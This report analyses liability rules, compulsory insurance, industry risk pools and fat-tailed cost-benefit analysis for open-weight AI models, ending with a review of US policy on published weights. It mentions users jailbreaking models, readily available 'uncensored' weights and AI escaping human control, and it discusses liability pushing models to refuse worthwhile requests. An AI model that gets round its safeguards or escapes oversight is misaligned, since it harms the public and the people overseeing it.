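| $1 trillion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Saving to society | $100 million | $16 billion |

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses as a reference point an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. It also cites $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina. The richest developers could pay for a disaster like Katrina, so liability can work for them at that scale. But even a company worth $1 trillion would count only a sixteenth of the harm from a pandemic, because it could not pay for the rest.

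A company's market value is an imperfect measure of its assets. Much of it consists of expected profits, which could vanish if a catastrophe drove away customers or led governments to shut the company down. The threat of losing their investment would still deter shareholders, but the victims might collect little. A rich company can also put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, which is why Shavell considers extending liability to parent companies and shareholders.

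The first row of the table applies to a small non-profit that publishes weights, and $1,000 will not pay for much safety testing. A rich foreign publisher may still be judgment-proof in practice, because victims can collect only from property that their courts can reach. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) identifies cross-border harm as a particular weakness of existing liability rules. Stricter liability in one country could therefore restrain its large companies while publishers with less to lose continue to release open models.

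### A criminal between the developer and the victim

The law would normally make the misuser pay first, but misusers are often judgment-proof too. Few people who would pay $5,000 for a model, as in the running example, could compensate their victims for $2 million of harm.

That is an argument for making somebody else pay the remainder. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) studies platforms that connect users with firms, some of them harmful. The platform needs to be liable only if the harmful firms cannot pay in full. Liability for the remaining harm then gives it more reason to raise its prices and to find and block those firms. Similarly, a host that had to pay for the harm its misusers cause would buy the $10 check described earlier, because the check prevents far more harm than it costs. A developer that publishes weights has no users to check, so liability can affect only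 whether it publishes, what it publishes and how well it protects the model first.

Courts may refuse to connect the developer with the crime. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer might argue that a user who "jailbreaks" a model (gets round its safeguards) has broken the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. The paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated attacks, because otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and blame whoever defeated them. The defence looks even weaker for published weights, since "uncensored" versions are easy to find.

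American courts have been cautious about holding sellers liable for harm their customers cause. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to find out whether a buyer holds a driving licence. Courts have also generally declined to extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who merely sell dangerous goods. In gun cases, for instance, courts usually reason that the danger comes from improper use rather than from the sale.

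### What the law requires of open-weight developers

In the United States, open-weight developers mainly face ordinary negligence law. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unsettled how far that law makes them liable for foreseeable misuse, but rejects the view of some in the industry that they should never be liable. Many of the first injury lawsuits over language models concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to kill themselves, so they offer limited guidance on fraud or cyber attacks by third parties. New laws in California and New York require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse, which could help a court decide what reasonable care involves.

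A licence does little to change the developer's position. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that permissive licences leave little legal room for restrictions on later use. A disclaimer in the licence may bind the person who downloads the model, but a stranger robbed by that person never agreed to the disclaimer.

The European Union is extending strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, through a revised directive. Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that gives away a model may benefit from the exemption, while a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services has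 a weaker claim to it. Victims must still show that the product was defective, and it is unclear when a model's usefulness to criminals would count as a defect. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, also favours an exemption for non-commercial, fully open-source AI, while accepting that open release may increase misuse. The exemption would protect publishers that create large benefits and earn nothing from them, but also those whose releases do more harm than good.

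### Attacks that nobody can trace

Victims can sue a developer only if they can show that its model contributed to the attack. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no record of how people use the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that users can also remove watermarks and other labels, so the developer can't rely on those either.

If victims could identify the model in only one attack in ten, even a developer with unlimited assets would expect to pay only a tenth of the harm. The precaution in the example would then save it $10 million, the same as if it had only $10 billion in assets. Courts could in principle correct this by multiplying damages by ten when victims identified the model. But $100 billion of harm would then lead to a $1 trillion judgment, which few developers could pay, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

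The difficulty of tracing harm also gives developers a bad reason to prefer open weights to hosted access. A host's records can help victims prove their case, so strict enforcement against hosts could encourage some developers to publish their weights instead, or to keep fewer logs.

Ramakrishnan worries about a similar effect on safety testing. A company that discovers a danger creates evidence that victims may use against it, although it can also cite its testing as proof that it took care. Liability can therefore discourage developers from looking for risks that outsiders depend on them to find. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan wants government or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

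### Benefits the developer does not collect

Making developers pay for all the harm can also reduce use too much. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, would treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which can injure others even when the people responsible are careful. But open-weight developers, unlike most tiger owners, create large benefits for people who never pay them.

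The difficulty affects individual answers as well as whole releases. Suppose a user asks for code worth $200 to them, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will use it to steal $50,000. The expected harm is $50, which is less than the code is worth, so the model should supply it. A developer that earns 10 cents from the request but must pay for any theft will make the model refuse. Under a negligence rule, the developer would owe nothing as long as supplying the code was reasonable.

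Weil and Shavell both answer this objection by proposing subsidies for the outside benefits, alongside strict liability for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's choice about a particular request. A developer that receives a grant for building the model is still better off refusing to write the code. The subsidy would have to reward the risky but useful answers themselves, and a government is unlikely to know which answers those are.

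A weakness of negligence is that a court must judge whether a release was reasonable. Weil argues that courts look for a precaution the developer failed to take, so negligence fails when no known precaution would have helped. Ramakrishnan disagrees because a court can find that the release itself was careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company can be negligent for selling a medicine too harmful for anyone to take. That answers the legal objection, but a judge would still need an estimate of the release's benefits and harms, which even specialists may dispute.

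### Why extreme risks are different

Higher liability for one kind of harm can partly make up for weak liability for another. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, analyse products such as self-driving cars, which can cause both ordinary accidents and, more rarely, harm so large that full liability is impractical. They find that making a company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can improve welfare. If the company's safety research reduces both kinds of risk, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of research and the right degree of automation.

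When research can target the extreme risk alone, making the company pay more for ordinary accidents does not reward that research, because it does little to reduce those payments. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better than liability in that case.

Their model covers accidental failures, not criminals who look for the weakest safeguard, but the distinction also applies to misuse. Better account monitoring may stop both fraudsters and people planning a major attack, so higher damages for fraud would encourage developers to improve it. Removing knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a model does not reduce fraud, so those damages would give developers no reason to do it. Requiring approval before release has a clearer advantage for safeguards of this kind.

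### Compulsory insurance

If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $100 billion, its assets would no longer limit what it paid. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would charge $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The precaution would cost $50 million and lower the premium by $100 million, so the developer would take it. The developer would also have to pay the premium before releasing the model, so it would not go ahead with the release that earned only $30 million.

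Developers have little reason to buy this much cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments already require drivers to carry insurance for the same reason.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that requiring liability insurance works well if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, but may backfire if it cannot. For example, a developer without insurance would spend $5 million on a precaution that saves it $10 million, but it would not do so if it were fully insured and the insurer, unable to verify the precaution, charged the same premium either way.

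Requiring developers to hold a minimum level of assets, instead of insurance, would leave them with something to lose. Yet both requirements can exclude people whose activities are worthwhile. A non-profit might want to publish weights worth $500 million to users, with $200 million of expected harm, but be unable to afford either the premium or the reserves.

Insurers have started to sell AI liability policies. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites one from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, but warns that insurance can encourage carelessness unless liability depends on the care a company takes. The largest losses are also the hardest to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that ordinary policies typically exclude the kind of catastrophic risks that matter most here.

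Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, recommends a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophes. A specialised insurer could then afford the expertise to inspect them. Trout would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still carry the risk. Insurers have a mixed record as private regulators. Some have paid for safety research and enforced strict standards, while others have underpriced their policies to win customers or made only superficial checks. With open weights, an insurer could test the original model but would struggle to monitor what people later did with it.

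### Sharing the bill

The American nuclear industry already pools some of its risk. Each reactor operator carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute, up to a limit set by law. They also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) credits this mutual with an important role in the industry's self-regulation and proposes a similar one for AI. For larger losses, it suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

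A nuclear insurer can visit every reactor, and after an accident it is clear which one failed. An insurer could also inspect the few companies that make the leading hosted models. But there are more open-weight publishers, and many are outside the country where an attack might occur.

Friedman proposes that when a frontier company cannot pay for a catastrophe, the rest of the industry should cover the shortfall. Imagine ten companies with $10 billion each, any one of which could cause $100 billion of harm. If one did, the other nine would have to pay $90 billion between them. A precaution that cut the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would reduce each company's expected losses by $10 million. If the precaution cost $50 million, no company would fund it alone, but all ten would gain if each contributed $5 million.

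Companies may take more risks if their competitors help pay for the harm they cause. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that competitors should pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own assets. That company would then be no more careless than it is now, when victims bear the remaining losses, and its competitors would have a reason to monitor it. It is uncertain how well they could do this, since each company keeps its methods secret from the others.

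Friedman would charge riskier companies more, judging risk by measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These reflect a developer's size better than its care, so a company could double its spending on safeguards and still owe the same share. A foreign publisher beyond the court's reach would contribute nothing. Companies in the pool would also have a financial reason to oppose each other's open releases, including those that benefit the public.

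### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes a different remedy for disasters too large to insure. Courts would impose punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases where a catastrophe could easily have happened.

Suppose the developer with $10 billion also has a 20% chance of a smaller incident that reveals the same danger. Its 0.2% chance of losing everything in the catastrophe already gives it an expected bill of $20 million. Extra damages of $900 million for the smaller incident would add $180 million, bringing the expected bill to the full $200 million. If the $50 million precaution halves both chances, it cuts that bill by $100 million, so the developer takes it.

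The court would have to know how much more often near misses happen than catastrophes. In the example the ratio is 100 to 1, but nobody has the records to estimate it for an unprecedented attack. The method also works only if the same precaution prevents both kinds of incident, and that condition fails in Chen and Hua's case of targeted research. A developer facing $900 million in extra damages for a near miss would also have a strong incentive to conceal it.

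### A bill on catastrophic harm

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published a model bill for American states. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues that it applies an established rule for ultrahazardous activities to the most powerful AI systems. Under the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, frontier developers would be strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

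- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

Under the bill, victims could recover the whole amount from any frontier developer in the chain that produced the model. If a company with few assets modified a richer company's model, victims could sue the richer one. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those involving modified versions. This would make it harder for developers to blame a later user, though they could still dispute what was foreseeable.

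The thresholds exclude most everyday misuse. The $200 million of annual harm in the running example would not reach the property threshold, so victims would have to rely on existing law unless the harm disrupted infrastructure or injured enough people. The bill also covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, so an equally dangerous model from a developer that had never used that much would be exempt.

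Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a broader objection to strict liability. Many victims have already bought health or other insurance. A company's liability policy duplicates that cover, and the company passes on the cost through higher prices. Strict liability can reduce accidents and still leave people worse off if the duplicate insurance costs more than the added safety is worth. In the example, the precaution produces a net gain of $50 million, so duplicate insurance costing more than $50 million would outweigh it.

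This counts more against strict liability for routine injuries than against a rule limited to catastrophes, where a small reduction in risk can be worth a great deal. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* defends liability without fault for physical injuries, partly because the risks are separate and insurable. But a pandemic injures so many people at once that an insurer cannot use premiums from the unaffected to pay the victims.

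The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. A small company that met the bill's definition of a frontier developer could owe $100 billion but lose only the assets it had. Liability under the bill for published weights would also end after five years, although people could keep using them.

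## What happens to cost-benefit analysis when the worst cases are catastrophic?

Regulators who tax a release, insurers who cover it and judges who decide whether it was reasonable all need an estimate of its expected harm. The running example used an assumed figure of $2 million per misuser. But for the worst attacks, most of the expected harm may come from events larger than any on record, in which case the estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

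### An average that depends on the worst case

Suppose that releasing a model adds a 1% chance each year of an incident costing more than $1 billion. If such an incident happens, let the chance that it costs more than *x* billion dollars be

P(loss > *x*) = *x*^(−0.8)

This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.8. A lower index means that extreme losses are more common. Half of these incidents cost less than about $2.4 billion, but one in 250 costs more than $1 trillion.

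Losses between $2 billion and $4 billion are 57% as likely as losses between $1 billion and $2 billion, but they are twice as large, so they add 15% more to the average. Each further doubling also adds 15% more than the one before it, so the average is infinite unless losses have an upper limit.

| Largest possible loss | Average loss |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $6.2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $12 billion |
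| $10 trillion | $21 billion |
| $100 trillion | $36 billion |
| No limit | Infinite |

Leaving everyday misuse aside, suppose the release gives legitimate users $180.5 million a year, as in the running example. If no loss can exceed $1 trillion, the expected harm is 1% of $12 billion, or $120 million, and the release is worthwhile. Raising that limit to $100 trillion increases the expected harm to $360 million, which exceeds the benefit. The release stops being worthwhile at a limit of about $5 trillion. Nobody can observe the limit, and past losses are little help in estimating it, because even a record of 100 such incidents would have a 67% chance of including none above $1 trillion.

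A distribution has a fat tail when extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. Economists often use the term more broadly for any tail that shrinks more slowly than exponentially, which includes some distributions with finite averages. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions of global warming that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one, nearly 400 times as high.

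Some historical harms appear to have tails as fat as the one in the example. In 2020 Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied about 70 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found that the average death toll would be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. For data breaches, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated in 2010 that the number of identities exposed had a tail index of about 0.7. But Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest later found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, described breach sizes well. Neither set of data measures the harm from AI misuse, since the epidemics were natural and the breach studies counted stolen identities rather than financial losses.

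### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails arise whenever people have to learn about extreme risks from limited data. Let *Y* be the logarithm of future consumption, measured as a multiple of today's. Suppose that *Y* follows a bell curve with a known centre but an unknown spread. An analyst with a finite number of observations has to average over all the spreads that could have produced them. This turns the bell curve into a Student-*t* distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. More data raise the power, but no finite amount makes the tails thin.

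The theorem also relies on risk aversion, which means that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. Weitzman sets the value of an extra dollar at *C*^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much. Because *C* = e^*Y*, this value grows exponentially as *Y* falls, while the probability shrinks only as a power. The expected value of one more certain dollar in the future is therefore infinite, which implies that society should give up nearly everything today to provide it. If η were zero, a dollar would be worth the same at every level of consumption, and the result would not hold.

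How far into the tail this happens depends on how much people know. If η is 2 and the probability density shrinks with the twentieth power of the fall in *Y*, the product of probability and value starts to grow only when consumption has dropped to about 1/22,000 of today's level, which is hard to take seriously. If data are so scarce that the density shrinks with only the fifth power, the product starts to grow at 8% of today's level, which is a conceivable catastrophe. Data on the worst kinds of AI misuse are scarce.

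To keep the answer finite, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, below which people die. The floor depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If survival is worth 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and an extra dollar there is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth today. If survival is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, an extra dollar at the floor is worth about a million times what it is worth today. Under the dismal theorem, for any given amount of data, the expected value of a future dollar grows without bound as the value placed on survival rises.

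### The critics and Weitzman's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman's utility function leads to absurd choices. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under that function, it should pay however small the chance of a collision, even 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

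Nordhaus also tested whether economic disasters have fat enough tails for the theorem to apply. In a simplified version of the model, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if η exceeds the tail index by more than one. Data on falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 gave an index of about 4, or 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lower figure, η would have to exceed 3.4, but Weitzman's illustrative value is 2. This result is reassuring about wars and commodity slumps but less so about a worldwide pandemic, because the countries in the data could still trade with an undamaged outside world.

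Another objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policy. If nothing could stop the asteroid, its tail would be irrelevant to any decision. The relevant risk of an AI release is the marginal risk, or how much the release adds to the tail.

Pindyck argues that an extra dollar may become very valuable, but not infinitely valuable, as consumption approaches zero. If its value has any upper limit, the expected gain from preventing disaster is finite. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one, because it may give a higher probability of moderately severe harm. In Pindyck's main example, the thin tail justifies more spending whenever the value of an extra dollar stops rising before warming reaches nearly 10°C. An analyst of AI policy should therefore not neglect fairly common billion-dollar attacks while worrying about the shape of the extreme tail.

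Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of that critique, agreed that the infinity is easy to remove. But the finite answer depends heavily on how the analyst cuts off the tail, just as the average loss above depended on whether the limit was $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Weitzman also rejected the suggestion that society could wait and correct its course later, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the air remains there after a century. Published weights present the same difficulty, but a host can still withdraw a model whose weights are unpublished.

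The critics are right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited sacrifice, and Weitzman doesn't claim otherwise in his reply. He also accepts that most cost-benefit analyses avoid the problem because the possible losses are limited. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle email fraud because it cannot destroy a civilisation, but the possible losses from helping someone engineer a pathogen have no such obvious limit.

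### Large risks are not marginal

Economists usually price deadly risks using the value of a statistical life, which American policymakers set at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). The figure means that a person would pay about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. The same person wouldn't necessarily pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance, because few people have that much money.

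A utility function from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows where the method breaks down. Let *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, set to 1 today, and death has a utility of zero. A year of life is then worth six times annual consumption, which is Jones's estimate for the average American. The table compares the share of consumption people would give up permanently to avoid a one-time risk of death with the share implied by scaling up from tiny risks.

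| Risk avoided | Scaled up from tiny risks | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 180% | 64% |

The method works well up to about 1%, but at 30% it gives an impossible answer.

The value of preventing one catastrophe also depends on whether society prevents others. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two possible disasters, each of which would halve consumption. With risk aversion of 2, society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent one while the other remained, but only 60% to prevent both. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But welfare is −5 if society prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both, so it should prevent only one. Paying to prevent the first disaster makes society poorer,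 so paying to prevent the second reduces welfare more.

Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which the best policy is to prevent the two lesser ones but not the greatest, so starting with the worst disaster isn't always right. They also find that spending on many small dangers can use up the money that would have gone to a large one.

These results apply to projects that are large relative to the economy, or to very large numbers of small ones. Restricting a single model worth $180.5 million a year to its users fits neither case, so the ordinary test still works for the cost of the restriction. A policy that slowed AI everywhere might be large enough to compete with pandemic preparedness or nuclear security, and governments would then need to consider them together.

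### Weighing growth against extinction

Jones models the largest trade-off of all, in which advanced AI brings rapid growth but might kill everyone. In the simple version, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use, and each year carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones says that these risk figures are made up. If *g* is the growth rate, δ the annual risk and *v* the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, society should keep using the AI as long as

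δ*v* < *g*

Today *v* is about 6, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and when *v* reaches 10 they should stop using it.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in all three cases is to stop immediately. The results are so sensitive to risk aversion because utility has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. In the earlier example, where risk aversion is 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction.

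Longer lives are an exception, because the gain and the loss are then both years of life. In a later presentation, Jones (2025) reports that people with risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates. Poorer people should also accept more risk. At a 2% annual risk, the average American should stop at once, but someone with the same utility function and half the consumption should continue.

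Extinction in Jones's model comes mainly from AI that escapes human control, whereas few kinds of misuse could kill everyone. The model also treats the use of AI as a single decision, but a policy on access can often reduce misuse and still keep most of the growth. Jones's percentages are therefore a poor guide to misuse, though the method of comparing lives with consumption still applies. For access, the relevant comparison is between the extra growth and the extra risk from widening it. With *v* at 6, a permanent 0.1% rise in everyone's consumption justifies an added one-time extinction risk of up to about 1 in 6,000. For an attack that would kill 1% of people, the limit is about 1 in 60, before counting any economic damage.

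Jones also assumes that everyone shares the gains and the danger equally. The victims of misuse may never have used the model, so the total benefits of wide access can exceed the total costs even when people who gain nothing from it suffer large losses.

### Benefits can have a long tail too

Wide access might help an unknown researcher find a cure for a major disease, or speed up growth for decades. An analysis that includes the worst attack but leaves out the best discovery is biased towards restriction. Suppose that the release in the first example also adds a 1% chance each year of a breakthrough, and that the value of breakthroughs follows the same distribution as the losses. If gains can reach $100 trillion and losses only $1 trillion, the two tails together add $240 million a year to the expected net benefit of release. If the limits are swapped, the tails subtract the same amount.

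Martin and Pindyck's framework covers such "bonanzas" as well as disasters, but risk aversion gives disasters more weight. In the utility function above, multiplying consumption by ten raises utility by 0.9, while halving it lowers utility by 1. A long tail of extra wealth therefore offsets a long tail of ruin only weakly. A long tail of cures offsets it much better, for the reason Jones gives. The analysis should count only the cures that wide access adds, just as it should count only the harm that wide access adds.

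### Rules for deciding without a reliable average

Instead of comparing averages, a regulator could cap the acceptable risk, for instance by forbidding any release that adds more than a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of a loss above $1 trillion. In the first example, with no limit on losses, that chance is about 1 in 25,000, so the regulator would forbid the release. The regulator wouldn't need to know the largest possible loss, but the rule treats a $1 trillion disaster and a $100 trillion disaster alike and ignores benefits. The cap would also have to cover releases as a group, since small risks can add up.

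Nordhaus offers a related test. Planners might design buildings for the worst earthquake they expect in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the best design stops changing, they can ignore even rarer ones. In the AI example, the decision changes between limits of $1 trillion and $10 trillion, so an analyst who stopped at $1 trillion would miss that change.

Insurance-style spending is money spent to make a disaster less likely or less severe. Suppose spending $50 million a year on defences would halve the chance of an incident in the example. The table shows the annual net benefit of three policies.

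| Policy | If losses can reach $1 trillion | If losses can reach $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | $60.5 million | −$179.5 million |
| Publish and pay for defences | $70.5 million | −$49.5 million |
| Do not publish | $0 | $0 |

If the model is going to be public, the defences are worth buying in both columns, because they save $60 million in one and $180 million in the other. An official can therefore approve them without settling the argument about the tail, but the decision whether to publish the model still depends on that argument.

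Minimax regret is one way to choose a policy using both columns. It compares how far each policy could fall short of the best policy in hindsight, and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Publishing could fall short by $179.5 million, publishing with defences by $49.5 million and not publishing by $70.5 million, so the rule selects publishing with defences. The rule doesn't require probabilities for the two columns, but someone still has to choose the columns, and that choice can change the result. If the higher limit were $1,000 trillion, the rule would select not publishing. That limit is not absurd, since 100 million deaths valued at $10 million each would reach it.

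The rule leads to worse decisions when people apply it to single events instead of averages. Publishing the model before a $1 trillion attack would bring a regret of about $1 trillion, compared with $180.5 million for withholding it needlessly. The rule would then forbid publication even if the chance of an attack were one in a billion. Adding a scenario in which the model leads to a $5 trillion cure would reverse the decision, however unlikely the cure was.

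Jones applies the insurance approach to the whole economy. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

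These figures concern catastrophic AI risk in general and depend on how much the spending reduces that risk, which nobody has measured. Pindyck stresses that insurance is worth buying only if it costs less than the protection is worth, and that a government facing a dozen catastrophes cannot spend 10% of GDP on each. Once a model's weights are public, the money has to go towards defences that work whatever model the attacker uses, such as disease surveillance and faster software repair.

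## How have governments valued misuse when deciding on open models?

Governments have had to decide on open weights without knowing how large the worst losses from misuse could be. They have mostly described the harm in words, although American regulators have a detailed method for estimating a rule's effects in money.

### What an official analysis requires

Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the president, sets out the method. In *Circular A-4*, Hay and Xie (2023) compare the original 2003 version with a revision OMB proposed 20 years later. OMB adopted a revised text in November 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025, so the 2003 version is in force again.

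An analysis starts from a baseline, an estimate of "the way the world would look absent the proposed action". For a ban on publishing American weights, the baseline would include the models that Chinese developers would publish anyway, so the analysis would credit the ban only with reducing marginal risk. The agency then compares alternatives and estimates their effects in money where it can. Where it cannot, it gives quantities, such as the number of attacks prevented, and describes any effects it cannot count.

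The choice of version affects the result. A $50 billion harm 20 years from now counts as $34 billion at the 2023 version's discount rate of 2%, but as $28 billion or $13 billion at the 2003 version's rates of 3% and 7%. The 2003 version also focuses on people in the United States and has agencies report effects abroad separately. Because anyone in the world can download published weights, the main total would leave out the effects on many of their users and victims.

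Agencies can apply the method to security rules too. The Commerce Department prepared a cost-benefit analysis for its rule on connected vehicles, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### What NTIA weighed

The first major American review of open weights produced a report instead of a regulation, so Circular A-4 did not apply. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024.

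NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) uses a strict version of marginal risk. It counts a risk or benefit only if it is greater with open weights than with closed weights, and greater than with other technology, such as a search engine. The risk or benefit must also come from future releases, beyond what people can already download. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

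NTIA considered harms from help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, automated cyber attacks, and wider social and geopolitical risks. It found that no model available at the time helped with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. It called the added risk of cyber attack "unclear" and thought phishing might be the most significant part of it in the near term. The benefits it considered included cyber defence, privacy, safety research and access for organisations with few resources.

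NTIA put no dollar values on the weapons and cyber risks. It called quantifying the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and concluded that the evidence neither showed that restrictions were warranted nor ruled out needing them in the future. A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) presents this as a call for monitoring without mandatory restrictions. Officials were to track indicators such as the lag between closed and open models and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

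When nobody has valued either side, the decision depends heavily on the default. NTIA started from a long-standing American policy of supporting wide access to digital technology, so it left publication unrestricted when the evidence was inconclusive. An agency that started from a licensing system could have treated the same evidence as a reason to keep licensing. Before NTIA's report came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had similarly argued that people tend to rely on whichever issue they already care about most, because many effects of open models are ambiguous or hard to quantify. CSET listed benefits and risks under five different priorities and warned readers not to treat a longer list as a larger total.

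NTIA also recognised that a government waiting for evidence to justify a restriction might get it only after a dangerous model was public. Some of the monitoring NTIA wanted now exists, including CAISI's tests of Chinese models and several estimates of the lag. These measure what models can do, but officials still have to work out what losses would follow.

### Why the diffusion rule exempted open weights

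Six months after NTIA's report, the Commerce Department controlled the export of model weights for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The bureau classed the rule as "significant", a category for which agencies must assess costs and benefits.

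In the preamble, the Bureau based its account of the danger on assessments by intelligence and homeland security officials. The officials expected advanced models to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and to support cyber attacks and mass surveillance. The Bureau also named benefits, including better access to healthcare, education and food, provided that the models were held by "validated entities operating under secure conditions".

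Published weights meet neither of those conditions, yet the Bureau exempted them. It judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". One reason was that the best open models were then less capable than the best closed ones. The controls also left out closed models weaker than the best open model, which fits the idea of marginal risk. A ban on publication would also have faced a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated computer code as protected speech.

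The word "outweigh" implies that the Bureau compared costs and benefits, and "currently" implies that the comparison should be repeated. Open models have become much more capable since January 2025, though they still trail the best closed ones. The Bureau's comparison is therefore out of date if harm depends on what a model can do rather than on how it ranks against other models.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the rule remains legally in effect until the department formally repeals it. The department drafted a new rule on chip exports but withdrew it in March 2026 without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters.

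### The 2026 federal review

An executive order of June 2026 called for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the resulting framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the next day that officials were considering adding open-weight models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

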